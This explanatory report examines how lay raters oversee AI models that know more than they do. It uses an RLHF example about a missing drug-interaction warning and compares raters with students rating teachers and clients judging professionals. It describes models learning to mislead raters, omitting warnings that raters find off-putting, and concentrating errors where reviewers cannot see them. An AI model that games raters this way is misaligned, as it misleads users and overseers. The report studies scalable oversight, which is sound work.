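# Clients judging professionals as a guide to overseeing AI models that know more than their raters

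## Background: people rating AI models that know more than they do

Companies that build AI models such as ChatGPT train them partly on people's opinions of their answers. Raters read pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. This works when raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but often they can't, because the model draws on more medicine, law or accountancy than they have learned. People have always faced the same difficulty when hiring doctors and lawyers whose work they could not check.

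Suppose a man who takes verapamil for his blood pressure catches COVID-19 and asks an AI model whether he can also take the antiviral Paxlovid. The model produces two answers, and a rater with no medical training has to choose between them. Answer A is a short, friendly note that there is no known interaction and that he should take both as prescribed and get some rest. Answer B is longer, with a warning that the combination could lower his blood pressure too far and advice to call a pharmacist before the first dose. The rater can't tell whether the warning is needed or is just the usual AI overcaution, and she picks A.

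The woman and her two answers are invented, but the mistake in A is real. ASHP's *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients*, a December 2023 press release from an American pharmacists' society, describes a test in which ChatGPT answered that nobody had reported an interaction between these drugs. They can interact and lower the patient's blood pressure too far. Science-Based Medicine, a site that reviews medical claims, traces the problem to ritonavir, one of the two drugs in Paxlovid. Newer models may well get this pair right, but the woman's position is the same whichever drugs are in the question. She is a *lay rater*, a person without specialist knowledge who scores a model's answers for training or evaluation.

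### How her choice becomes a training signal

The method that turns her choice into a change in the model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the rest into four steps:

1. Raters compare answers. Here, the rater prefers A to B.
2. If several raters judged the same pair, the company combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote.
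3. The company fits a *reward model* to the choices. This is a second model that gives any answer a score, and the score reflects how much raters would like it.
4. The company trains the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual mathematics for step 3. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of the two answers. The reward model's predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

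P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

so only the difference between the scores matters. The fitting procedure adjusts the reward model to keep a penalty small, and the penalty for each pair is −ln P(chosen over rejected). Suppose both answers start with the same score. The predicted probability is 50% and the penalty is 0.69. Moving A two points ahead of B raises the probability to 88% and cuts the penalty to 0.13. Moving B two points ahead, as a pharmacist would want, raises the penalty to 2.13. So the procedure moves A ahead.

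In step 4 the original model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the model drifts too far from its starting point, which helps keep it from producing nonsense. Neither the score nor the penalty depends on whether verapamil and Paxlovid interact. As Lambert points out, the rater only has to prefer the "chosen" answer to the alternative shown, and sometimes both are wrong.

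RLHF rests on the intuition that people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one. This is reasonable for a poem, a summary, or the tone of a reply to someone in distress. It fails for the drug question, because recognizing the right answer takes the same knowledge as writing it.

### Why an unseen error costs the model nothing

Imagine that many raters judge this one pair, and that a share q of them choose A. The best-fitting gap between the scores is then ln(q / (1 − q)). With some invented raters:

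| Who rates the pair | Share choosing A | Score gap in favor of A |
|---|---|---|
| Lay raters who like both answers equally | 50% | 0 |
| Lay raters, most of whom prefer A's brevity and calm | 70% | +0.85 |
| The same lay raters, with pharmacists as one rater in ten | 63% | +0.53 |
| Pharmacists only, with the odd slip | 5% | −2.94 |

When lay raters like both answers equally, the gap is zero, so the model is not penalized for leaving out the warning and training does not correct the omission. When the omission makes the answer more pleasant to read, training reinforces the omission. Including a few specialists among the raters does not fix this. Even if every pharmacist chose B, pharmacists would have to make up about 29% of the raters before A lost its advantage.

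Adding more lay raters makes matters worse. Coyne notes that Condorcet's old result about juries can support majority voting on factual questions. If voters decide independently and each is more likely right than wrong, a larger group is more reliable. But if each is more likely wrong, a larger group is less reliable. For example, if each rater has a 30% chance of correctly choosing B, a majority of three gets it right 22% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 8%. Companies also check ratings by measuring how much raters agree with each other, but this doesn't reveal a shared blind spot, because raters who have the same one agree closely.

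The table simplifies. A reward model learns from many different pairs, so pharmacists' choices elsewhere in the data might teach it to favor warnings about drugs. Human ratings are also only one part of modern training. In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward a model for answers that pass an automatic check, and Lambert describes how models now supply many of the preference judgments that people once made. Nobody outside the leading companies knows the exact mix. But the weakness is familiar enough that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common errors in preference data, with fact-checking and expert labels among the remedies.

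Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between what the developer wants (such as correct answers), what hurried human raters approve of, and what the reward model scores highly. Training directly optimizes only the reward model's score. If rhetoric sways the raters, the reward model will tend to score rhetoric highly, and a model that learns to raise its score with rhetoric will sway the raters too.

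The pressure also changes which errors are left. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that optimizing AI agents that do safety research concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which raters can see 50, and training removes 45 of the visible ones. The raters see errors fall by 90%, but the true fall is 45%, and they can't see 50 of the 55 errors that remain.

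### Exploitation and sincere error

In this report, the *expert* is the party that knows more, whether a human professional or an AI model. The *client* is the person who relies on the expert's work but cannot fully judge it. *Exploitation* means that the expert gains from the client's ignorance and leaves the client worse off. A dentist who drills a healthy tooth gains money, while a model gains reward during training. When applied to models, "exploitation" does not imply intention. A *sincere error* is bad advice that the expert believes is good, as when a doctor prescribes an outdated treatment in good faith.

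Whether a model believed its flawed answer is an awkward test. A more workable one is whether that answer earned more reward than the correct answer would have earned from the same raters. If the model left out the interaction because its training text hardly mentioned it, and raters would have liked an answer with the warning just as well, the omission is the counterpart of a sincere error. But if warnings became rarer during training because raters found them off-putting, the model gained from the raters' ignorance. This is exploitation, even though nobody at the company wanted it and the model need not have planned anything. Wen and colleagues stress that the behavior they study was unintended by the developers.

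The patient reads the same sentence and runs the same risk in both cases, though the remedies differ. Training on more medical text might correct the sincere error, but it would do little about an omission that raters keep rewarding.

In *Warmup*, part of an essay on handing AI safety research over to AI, John Wentworth tells a similar story about a Client and an Expert. The Expert may deliver something that looks right and conceal the problems, which is presumably lucrative. Or a well-intentioned Expert may guess wrong about what the Client wants. Wentworth expects the Client's ignorance to be the main obstacle to outsourcing this kind of work, however honest the Expert is. This is a judgment from experience, not a measurement, but the reward arithmetic above also supports it.

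Some exploitation is easy to catch. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model scores them highly. Any reader can see that something is wrong with such an answer and throw it away, which is why Wen and colleagues consider a model that fools only the reward model less harmful than one that fools people. Readers of Answer A can't easily see that anything is wrong with it.

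### How wide the gap is in late 2026

Cases like the drug question now arise well beyond a few specialist subjects. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2026) notes that AI systems are approaching and surpassing expert performance across a broad range of tasks, while even the best human experts know one narrow area. A cardiologist who rates an answer about contract law is a lay rater. Lambert reports that the strongest models already write better example answers for training than most human writers can supply at scale. Many raters therefore judge answers they could not have written and, in technical subjects, often cannot check.

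Research on this problem is called *scalable oversight*, or "amplified oversight" in *Human-AI Complementarity* by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The aim is supervision that stays reliable when the model knows important things its overseers don't, or even when it deliberately tries to mislead them. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues illustrate the problem with a challenge from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), in which people with no clinical training try to get a model to give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. Proposed methods include having models criticize each other's answers in front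 of a human judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### The claim about clients and professionals

There is little experience of scalable oversight to draw on, so it is natural to look for a similar human situation. Students' ratings of their teachers are an obvious candidate, because students also know less than the people they rate. This report examines the claim that clients judging doctors, lawyers and financial advisers are a better guide. These professionals sell advice that clients cannot check, and may earn more by giving worse advice. Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was the one they needed. They have begun to place AI in the same category. *From Digital Distrust to Codified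 Honesty* (2025) treats a model that people consult directly as another expert whose expertise the consumer cannot adequately evaluate.

People who already use the comparison draw opposite lessons from it. One commenter on Cotra's essay likens the model to a lawyer and its overseer to a business owner who needs a contract. The commenter argues that this problem is centuries old and still has no good solution, since an owner who also knew the law would usually get a much better contract. The blogger yondonfu, in *Supervising unreliable experts*, sees the same history as a success, because much of the world economy runs on organizations that manage to supervise experts they cannot fully trust. Both could be right about different failures, since a business owner will notice a late contract but may never notice a missing clause.

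Unlike a patient judging a doctor, a paid rater doesn't bear the consequences of bad advice, and will probably never learn what happened to someone who followed it. Some companies also collect choices from their own users, who are closer to the patient's position, but a user who picks the friendlier answer has usually not yet acted on it.

Whether the claim holds depends on which failures of a more knowledgeable party a less knowledgeable one can detect. The man with COVID-19 would notice a rude answer at once, but he might not notice the missing warning until he stood up and felt faint, and even then he could easily blame the virus.

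## Choosing a human comparison: students rating teachers or clients judging professionals

A patient, a medical student and a second doctor could sit through the same consultation and notice quite different mistakes. Evidence about one of them is an unreliable guide to the others, so anyone deciding how far to trust lay raters first has to decide who those raters resemble.

### Six questions to ask of a comparison

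It helps to start from a particular rating job, because "people rating AI" covers too many. A programmer who rates a short function she could have written herself is in a different position from the woman who chose between two answers about verapamil. Once the job is clear, answer six questions about it, and then answer them again for each human comparison:

1. How large is the knowledge gap? The test is whether the judge could have found the mistake unaided. A surgeon who rates tax advice has a large gap.
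2. Who decides what is needed? Someone who orders a blue door can see whether the door is blue. Someone with a headache leaves it to the doctor to decide what the problem is, and has no order to compare the treatment with.
3. When does the result show? It may take years, or look exactly like bad luck.
4. What does the expert gain from? An expert who earns more from a worse answer needs closer watching than one on a flat salary.
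5. Do other experts check the work? If they do, clients may get good service without being able to judge it.
6. Do ratings change the expert's behavior? If they do, the work drifts toward whatever pleases, and last year's evidence that ratings were accurate may no longer hold.

The best comparison to borrow evidence from is the one whose answers most closely match those for AI raters. The mismatches also show in which direction the borrowed evidence will be off. For instance, if clients sometimes see how things turned out and raters never do, clients probably catch mistakes more often than raters will.

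These questions apply to both human and machine experts. Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research organization Ought, asks his audience to imagine deciding on laser eye surgery with the help of experts who care only about the score they receive. The person deciding can't just wait for the results, which may be years away and hard to interpret. She also can't check the experts' reasoning, because they know more than she does.

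The table below compares an untrained person's rating of a technical answer with three human situations. "Peers" are people who could have done the work themselves, such as two cardiologists reading each other's case notes. The scores are judgments, and some readers will disagree with one or two of them.

| Question | Lay rater and AI model | Student and teacher | Peer and peer | Client and professional |
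|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | Large | Close: large, but shrinks during the course | Poor: small | Close: large and lasting |
| Who decides what is needed | Often the model | Partial: mostly the syllabus | Poor: either could | Close: often the professional |
| When the result shows | Rarely, to the rater | Partial: at the exam or in later courses | Poor: often on reading | Partial: within days, or never |
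| What the expert gains from | The score | Partial: salary, with ratings counting toward promotion | Partial: standing among peers | Partial: fees and repeat business |
| Checks by other experts | Some, unevenly | Partial: shared exams in some courses | Poor: the rater is an expert | Close: some, unevenly |
| Effect of ratings on behavior | Direct, through training | Partial: through promotion and complaints | Partial: through revision and reputation | Partial: through income and reputation |

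Peer rating is the easiest comparison to rule out. It suits the programmer and her short function, but it leaves out the problem in the drug question, where the rater knows less than the model. Choosing between students and clients is harder than it looks, partly because researchers have studied students so well.

### What students can tell about their teachers

The most famous experiment is also one of the weakest. In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly gave an actor an impressive fake biography, called him Dr. Fox, and had him lecture for an hour on mathematical game theory in the education of physicians, a subject he knew nothing about. Armstrong (1980) describes a talk made of meaningless words, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, which the actor gave on three occasions to 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. They found it clear and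 stimulating, and none of them realized it was nonsense.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds because it had no comparison lecture with real content. The questionnaire also favored Dr. Fox more than popular accounts suggest. As Walker points out, over 90% of listeners said the lecture had stimulated their thinking, but the questionnaire didn't include a question about whether they had understood it. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original video to several new groups of students and got the same high ratings. But when they asked students directly about learning, they found that the students had enjoyed the lecture without believing they had learned from it. So the original audience may have been less gullible than the people who treated its enjoyment ratings as a measure of learning. A company makes the same mistake when it asks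 raters which answer they prefer and treats the result as a measure of accuracy.

A better-designed follow-up varied both the liveliness of the lecture and the amount of content. According to the abstract in Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, 207 students rated the lecture and then took a 26-item test. More content and livelier delivery each raised test scores. Ratings reflected the amount of content when the delivery was flat, but students gave an entertaining lecturer similar ratings however much the lecture covered.

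An experiment with a one-hour lecture can't show whether students recognize a good teacher after a whole course. The best evidence on that comes from the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns cadets to professors at random in its compulsory courses. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used the records of 10,534 cadets there. Every section of introductory calculus followed the same syllabus and sat the same exam. The professors divided the marking by question, so a lenient marker could not raise the grades of only their own students. Cadets then had to take further mathematics and engineering courses, so Carrell and West could measure how well each professor's students did later.

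Professors with higher student ratings tended to have students who did better in the introductory course (a correlation of 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none) but worse in the later courses (−0.31). The calculus professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth best in student ratings. Students rewarded real help with the upcoming exam, but they marked down professors whose teaching helped them in later courses, after the ratings were in.

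The exam was misleading too. The same bottom-ranked professor came seventh best on introductory exam results, and across professors, rankings on introductory and later results correlated at −0.68. (Carrell and West's main statistical model also gives a negative relationship, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.) They can only guess why, but professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught more narrowly toward it. This is a reason for caution about checking raters against a quick objective test, because an objective measure can still reward the wrong thing. The effects were small, however. A professor one standard deviation better than average improved students' results by only about 5% of a standard deviation.

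Defenders of student ratings could cite a large literature that seemed to support them. In 1981 Peter Cohen pooled studies that compared sections of the same course and found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and achievement. He concluded that students do "a pretty good job" of telling teachers apart by how much they have learned. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, reexamined this evidence and found that the large correlations came mostly from very small studies. With only five sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so if journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to report very large correlations. Two 1953 studies of introductory psychology, with five sections each, found correlations of 0.89 and −0.80, while the largest study, with 190 sections, found 0.04.

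Across all 97 studies, Uttl and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.23 between ratings and learning. When they kept only the 34 studies that allowed for differences in students' earlier knowledge or ability, and corrected for the excess of striking results among small studies, the estimate fell to −0.06, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.07. They concluded that ratings and learning are unrelated.

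If most teachers of a standardized course get similar results, as the small effects at the Air Force Academy suggest, even an excellent judge would struggle to rank them. A correlation near zero among ordinary teachers therefore doesn't prove that students would miss a disastrous one. But it does mean that a university can't use a modest difference in ratings to decide who teaches better, and a company that compares two fairly good models by lay ratings has a similar problem.

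### Why effort can feel like failure

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, studied why students misjudge how much they learn. They randomly split 149 physics students at Harvard into two groups for two classes late in the semester. In the first class, one group heard a polished lecture while the other worked on problems in small teams before seeing the solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class. Both methods used the same handouts, slides and solutions, so the only difference was whether students had to struggle with a problem before the instructor solved it.

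After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also said they would prefer lectures in all their physics courses. Deslauriers and colleagues argue that students took the extra effort as a sign of poor learning, while the smooth lecture gave them a false sense of understanding.

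The drug question can mislead raters in a similar way. Answer B gave the patient something to worry about and a phone call to make, while Answer A was easy to read and left him nothing to do. Even a diligent, well-meaning rater will choose A if they treat ease as a sign of quality.

A later paper, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, found a similar gap over whole courses. It reports that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little. It links the gap to how instructors ran the sessions, which suggests that students' misjudgment isn't fixed. Deslauriers and colleagues recommend warning students early in the semester that hard work may feel like failure, and describe a case where this helped.

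Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, ran a similar experiment with 146 second-year medical students, who worked through cases on high blood pressure and on reading electrocardiograms. The students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after the interactive session. They also felt that they had learned more, by 0.56 standard deviations, which is the opposite of the earlier result for feelings. One possible explanation is that more advanced learners are better judges of their own learning.

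The study's figures give some reason to doubt it. Nearly all the improvement on the test came from students whose earlier grades put them in the lower half of the class. Those in the upper half gained only 0.05 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero, yet felt they had learned 0.48 more. It seems that everyone liked the interactive session but only some learned more from it. With groups this size, the difference could be partly chance. Still, average feelings can match average results even if individuals can't tell what they have learned.

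### Are clients really the better guide?

Students are clients too, and some teachers can exploit them. Carrell and West note that a professor can inflate grades or cut difficult material to get better ratings. Teaching can therefore involve a conflict of interest, so the lack of one is not a reason to reject it as a comparison.

Teaching also has an independent measure of what the client got, which many professional settings lack. Researchers can randomly assign students to teachers and give them all the same test, but nobody does this with divorcing couples and their lawyers. Students may seem to be unusually poor judges largely because researchers were able to check their judgments. Patients' opinions of their doctors may be no more accurate, and a later section covers that evidence.

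Lay raters are also much more like students than clients. They read two answers, choose one and move on, as a student does when filling in a form at the end of a class. A client deals with a lawyer for a year and lives with the settlement. The teaching experiments are therefore probably the better guide to the narrow question of how people judge an explanation they have just heard.

The professional comparison better captures who decides what is needed. A syllabus usually settles most of what a calculus teacher will teach in advance. A dentist decides whether a tooth needs filling and then charges for filling it, and the patient has nothing to compare the decision with. The model that answered the drug question was in the dentist's position, because it had to decide whether there was a danger as well as how to describe it. A student's ignorance is also temporary if the teaching works, while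 a patient can have twenty years of excellent treatment and still be unable to read a scan.

Even researchers on teaching use medicine to explain why feelings are not enough. In *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, Deslauriers and McCarty say that we want a doctor's treatment to cure our disease, not just to make us feel that it is working.

So the claim is right about hidden needs and conflicts of interest but overstated about judgment. Teaching is the obvious comparison for rating an AI tutor's explanations. If the model tells people which medicine to take or whether to sign a contract, evidence from clients should weigh more, though the classroom experiments are still a warning about how pleasant answers win high ratings.

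### Does outsourcing to experts work at all?

John Wentworth, who told the story of the Client and the Expert, thinks that by default clients don't get good work out of experts they can't judge. If he's right, the professional comparison isn't reassuring. His 2023 essay, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, is about AI safety research, but most of the argument would also apply to hiring a plumber.

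Wentworth argues that a client who lacks expertise can't reliably choose a real expert over a confident fraud. He cites the programmer Paul Graham, who observed that someone without taste can't recognize a good designer from a portfolio, because awards and past jobs mostly reflect fashion and connections. In RLHF, the rater chooses which answers to reward instead of whom to hire, and a rater who can't tell expert reasoning from an imitation can't reliably reinforce the expert kind. Wentworth's most serious concern is that the client often doesn't know anything has gone wrong, and so can't fix it through trial and error.

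Jonathan Paulson replied in the comments that this "proves way too much". People hand mental work to others all the time, and most white-collar jobs consist of such work. Paulson thinks this is possible because it is often easier to be confident that work is correct than to do it. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone alone, and no chief executive of Boeing could design a whole aircraft, but their companies still make phones and planes that work.

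Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, answers that most successful outsourcing falls into a few easy cases, in which the client could have done the work, is buying a standard product such as a simple will, or only wants to keep up appearances. Otherwise, he says, the main safeguard is that experts can tell, to some extent, when other experts are getting it wrong. His example is medicine, where placebos easily fool patients but other doctors have at least some idea of what should work. He expects that Boeing's planes are "probably wildly suboptimal".

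That last reply is hard to accept without evidence about the planes. If every success counts as either an easy case or a disguised failure, no example could show that outsourcing works. His point about doctors is much better, and in making it he partly concedes Paulson's. Outsourcing medicine can work, but that may be due more to other doctors than to the patient's judgment.

A more ordinary example in the same thread gets closer to the real disagreement. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write an app for keeping track of customers, and it was a mess. Another commenter, Simon Fischer, objected that nobody needs to write code to notice that software is slow and full of bugs. Wentworth agreed and said his uncle had noticed, but couldn't pick out a competent developer beforehand. Discovering the failure only after hiring the developer is bad, but much better than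 running a business on an app that loses every tenth customer without anyone noticing.

A commenter called DirectedEvolution turned this into a rule. A layperson can outsource very difficult work if experts can do it, if the client can offer a reward that motivates them, and if success is easy to see. President Kennedy didn't need to understand rockets to know whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and come back. Few patients could design a COVID-19 vaccine, but a conventional trial could show whether it worked. But that depends on somebody knowing how to run a trial. Louis XV had plenty of money to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but no standard way to test one.

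Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of the essay, also thought Wentworth had been uncharitable. She thinks validating an idea is generally easier than generating it. If this were mostly false, she argues, good ideas would have no advantage over bad ones in public debate, and someone who had solved a problem would be no more convincing than someone who hadn't. But she says people who rely on an AI for work they can't do need to take one step at a time, reflect at length on its proposals, and have strong protection against deception, which she says nobody yet knows how to build.

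Both sides are describing real tasks. Paulson's examples are mostly products whose important failures show up in use. A buyer would notice within a minute that an iPhone can't make calls. The missing drug warning doesn't show up that way, and Kosoy's general principle doesn't help a rater who has no pharmacist to ask. Wentworth advises clients to learn more about the subject, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. This is sensible for one business owner with one contract, but a company whose model answers questions about every branch of medicine and law would need a very large number of well-read raters.

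### What economists' models leave out

Economists have studied delegation for decades as the "principal-agent problem". The principal wants something done and the agent does it. Because the principal can't see everything, the agent can keep some extra benefit, such as higher pay or an easier day, which economists call an agency rent. Rents tend to grow when the work is complicated and hard to monitor, and to shrink when several agents compete for the work.

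Most principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if she can't see which one it took. We therefore can't simply treat a lay rater as the principal and an AI model as the agent and use these models to measure the problem. The assumption works well enough for a patient who suspects her dentist of needless drilling, but not for a rater who has never heard that Paxlovid can interact with verapamil, since she isn't wondering whether the AI left out the warning. Economists can add an unknown harmful action to the mathematics, but then the harm follows almost directly from having assumed the action, and the result doesn't show how often such actions exist.

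The economic models also fit AI oversight poorly because very few have a principal who reasons less well than the agent. When a model includes a party with limited reasoning, it is typically the agent, or both sides equally. Many results change when the assumptions change slightly, and most models assume that someone can enforce the contract. The theory is still useful for asking what an expert gains and who could notice, but it can't quantify how much an AI model will get away with.

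### Market pressure and training pressure

On the sixth question, professionals differ from AI models whichever profession we choose. A client's opinion affects a professional through money and reputation. An unhappy patient leaves, tells her friends or writes a bad review, and the doctor then decides how to respond. The doctor may become more agreeable or decide that the patient was wrong. Either way, she keeps her medical training, her license and perhaps her conscience.

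This pressure can still do damage. Deslauriers and colleagues report that a third of instructors who try active teaching eventually return to lecturing, and that many of them blame student complaints. If the results of their own experiment apply more widely, some of those students learned less because of their complaints. But two-thirds of the instructors carried on, and those who gave up presumably still knew how to teach actively.

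A rater's score doesn't pass through anybody's judgment in this way. Training uses it to adjust the numbers inside the model that produce its answers, and this can turn a mild preference into a nearly universal habit. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer the calm Answer A to the cautious Answer B, and that the untrained model is equally likely to give either. Write β for the weight of the penalty on drifting from the starting point. If training finds the best balance between the reward model's score and this penalty, then

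odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

If raters prefer Answer A to Answer B by 70–30, the best-fitting score gap makes e^(r_A − r_B) equal to 7/3. The trained model then gives Answer A 70% of the time with β = 1, matching the raters, 84% with β = 0.5, and 99.98% with β = 0.1. In this example, a weak penalty makes the model almost always give the answer most raters prefer. These figures are only illustrations, because real training runs don't reach this ideal balance and involve millions of other comparisons.

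If a town has two doctors, one breezy and one cautious, and 70% of patients prefer the breezy one, the cautious doctor keeps the other 30% and can go on warning them about their medicines. Patients of either doctor can get a second opinion from the other. If a company trains its model on the same preferences with a weak penalty, the model almost never gives the cautious answer, even to the 30% of users who would have chosen it.

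Companies also face market pressure, since users can leave and injured people can sue. But that pressure acts on the company, which then has to notice the fault and decide to train against it. Every copy of the model omits the warning until the company corrects the fault, though it can correct all the copies at once, which no medical association can do with its members.

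## Sorting an expert's failures by whether the client can detect them

A company can correct only the faults that somebody notices. Since the early 1970s, economists have sorted purchases by what buyers can notice, and their categories apply to advice as well as to goods.

### Canned tuna and credence goods

In 1970, Phillip Nelson separated the qualities that buyers can inspect before they pay from those they discover only in use. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) gives the style of a dress as an example of a *search quality*, since a shopper can look at it in the store. The taste of canned tuna is an *experience quality*, since she has to buy the tuna to taste it.

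A seller gains little by lying about a dress in an advertisement, because the shopper sees the dress before she pays. A seller who lies about tuna might sell each customer one can, but further sales depend on customers coming back. Nelson thinks this is enough to keep advertisers truthful about what a product is for, so a product sold as a stomach remedy probably is one. But buyers learn nothing from a claim that it is the most soothing stomach remedy, because the maker would say so whether or not it was true.

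Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added *credence qualities*, which are expensive to judge even after purchase. The can of tuna may have one too. If the label promises that the fishing boat spared the dolphins, the buyer can't confirm it by eating the tuna.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, explain that a patient's difficulty differs slightly from the tuna buyer's. She knows what she wants but can't see whether she got it, whereas the patient can often see that the pain has stopped but never knew what he needed. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, say that such a customer can typically judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. This becomes a problem when the same person makes the diagnosis and sells the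 cure, an arrangement that is usually cheaper than paying two people.

One AI answer can have all three kinds of quality. Anyone can see at a glance whether it is in French. A programmer can run the code to find out whether it works. But the man taking verapamil could follow the answer he was given exactly and still not know whether it included everything it should have.

### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

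Dulleck and colleagues use a garage to explain three ways an expert can fail a client. In *undertreatment*, the mechanic does too little, so the owner gets a bill and the car still won't run. In *overtreatment*, the mechanic replaces more parts than the car needs. In *overcharging*, the repair is fine, but the bill includes a filter the mechanic never changed.

In the drug question, Answer A was undertreatment because it left out a warning that the patient needed. If the drugs had not interacted, Answer B would have been mild overtreatment, causing some worry and a phone call.

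### What the client sees: a worked example

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, built a model of these failures that later experiments have borrowed. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert posts one price for a small service and another for a large one.
2. The client, who knows only the odds that his problem is major, decides whether to visit.
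3. The expert diagnoses the problem, always correctly.
4. The expert provides one of the services and charges one of the prices, and the client has to accept.

The large service solves any problem, but the small one solves only minor problems. In the 2011 experiment, the client's problem is major with probability 0.5, and solving it is worth 10 to the client whether it is major or minor. The small service costs the expert 2 to provide and the large one costs 6. A client who doesn't go to an expert gets 1.6.

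Suppose the expert charges 8 for the large service and 4 for the small one. The expert earns the price minus the cost. The client gets 10 if the problem is solved and 0 if it isn't, minus the price either way.

| What the expert does | Problem | Service | Bill | Expert earns | Client ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest service | Major | Large | 8 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Honest service | Minor | Small | 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
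| Undertreatment | Major | Small | 8 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 0 − 8 = −8 |
| Overcharging | Minor | Small | 8 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Overtreatment | Minor | Large | 8 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

The undertreated client knows exactly what happened. He has paid 8 and still has the problem. Since the small service always cures a minor problem, he can work out that his problem was major and that he got the small service. (This expert also billed him for the large one. With an honest bill of 4, she would have earned only 2 and he would have lost 4.)

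The overcharged client has his problem solved and pays 8, which leaves him with 2. The overtreated client and the client who needed the large service also end up with 2, and none of the three can tell which of them he is. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that the client is satisfied in three of the four possible combinations of problem and service.

The client doesn't even have much reason to be suspicious. Suppose one expert in five overcharges every client with a minor problem, and the rest are honest. Out of 100 clients, 50 have major problems and are honestly billed 8. The other 50 have minor problems, and 10 of them are dishonestly billed 8. A client billed 8 would be right to think the bill is probably honest, because only one in six of those bills is an overcharge.

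Knowing the truth might not change the client's behavior either. If he expected every expert to overcharge him, he would still make the visit, because he would get 2 from it and only 1.6 at home. But if he expected the small service and the large bill whatever his problem was, he would lose 3 on average by going, so he would stay away. Overcharging can therefore continue even when everybody expects it, while fear of undertreatment can stop clients from visiting experts at all.

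Overtreatment wastes resources because the expert spends 4 more than necessary and nobody benefits. Overcharging initially only moves money from the client to the expert, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that it does further harm if people who remember high bills put off their next medical check-up.

In this example overcharging earns the expert 6 and overtreatment only 2, so she has no reason to do unnecessary work if she can bill for it without doing it. Overtreatment becomes the problem when clients can see which service they received, which economists call *verifiability*. This is why people advise car owners to ask for the old part back. But a client who knows what he received often doesn't know whether he needed it, as *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) says of services such as medical and legal advice.

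If the client can see the service, the expert's temptation depends on her profit margin on each service. If she charges 4 for the small service and 8 for the large one, she earns 2 on either and gains nothing by recommending the wrong one. If she charges only 3 for the small service, she earns 1 from it and 2 from the large one, so she will want to overtreat. If she charges 5 for it, she will want to undertreat. A client who knew her costs could infer her incentive from the prices, but few patients know what a filling costs the dentist, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that such knowledge is a very strong assumption.

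*Liability* means the expert must provide a service sufficient to solve the problem. It rules out undertreatment but not the other two failures. In the 2011 experiment, liability helped a great deal, while verifiability helped very little. A later section discusses why.

### When a failed repair still pays

Undertreatment is harder to recognize in practice than in the model. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a wisdom tooth that starts to hurt some time after a check-up. The dentist may have neglected it, or it may have been healthy at the time. Many illnesses also go away by themselves, and patients then credit the last treatment.

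Even undertreatment that the client notices can be profitable. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models a client who can return to the same expert or look for another. In one of its examples, a car sometimes fails to start and the mechanic recommends new wiring. The owner agrees because it is cheap, but the car fails again a few days later. She goes back because that is easier than finding another garage, and the mechanic sells her the expensive repair as well. She can tell that the first repair failed, but not whether the mechanic expected it to.

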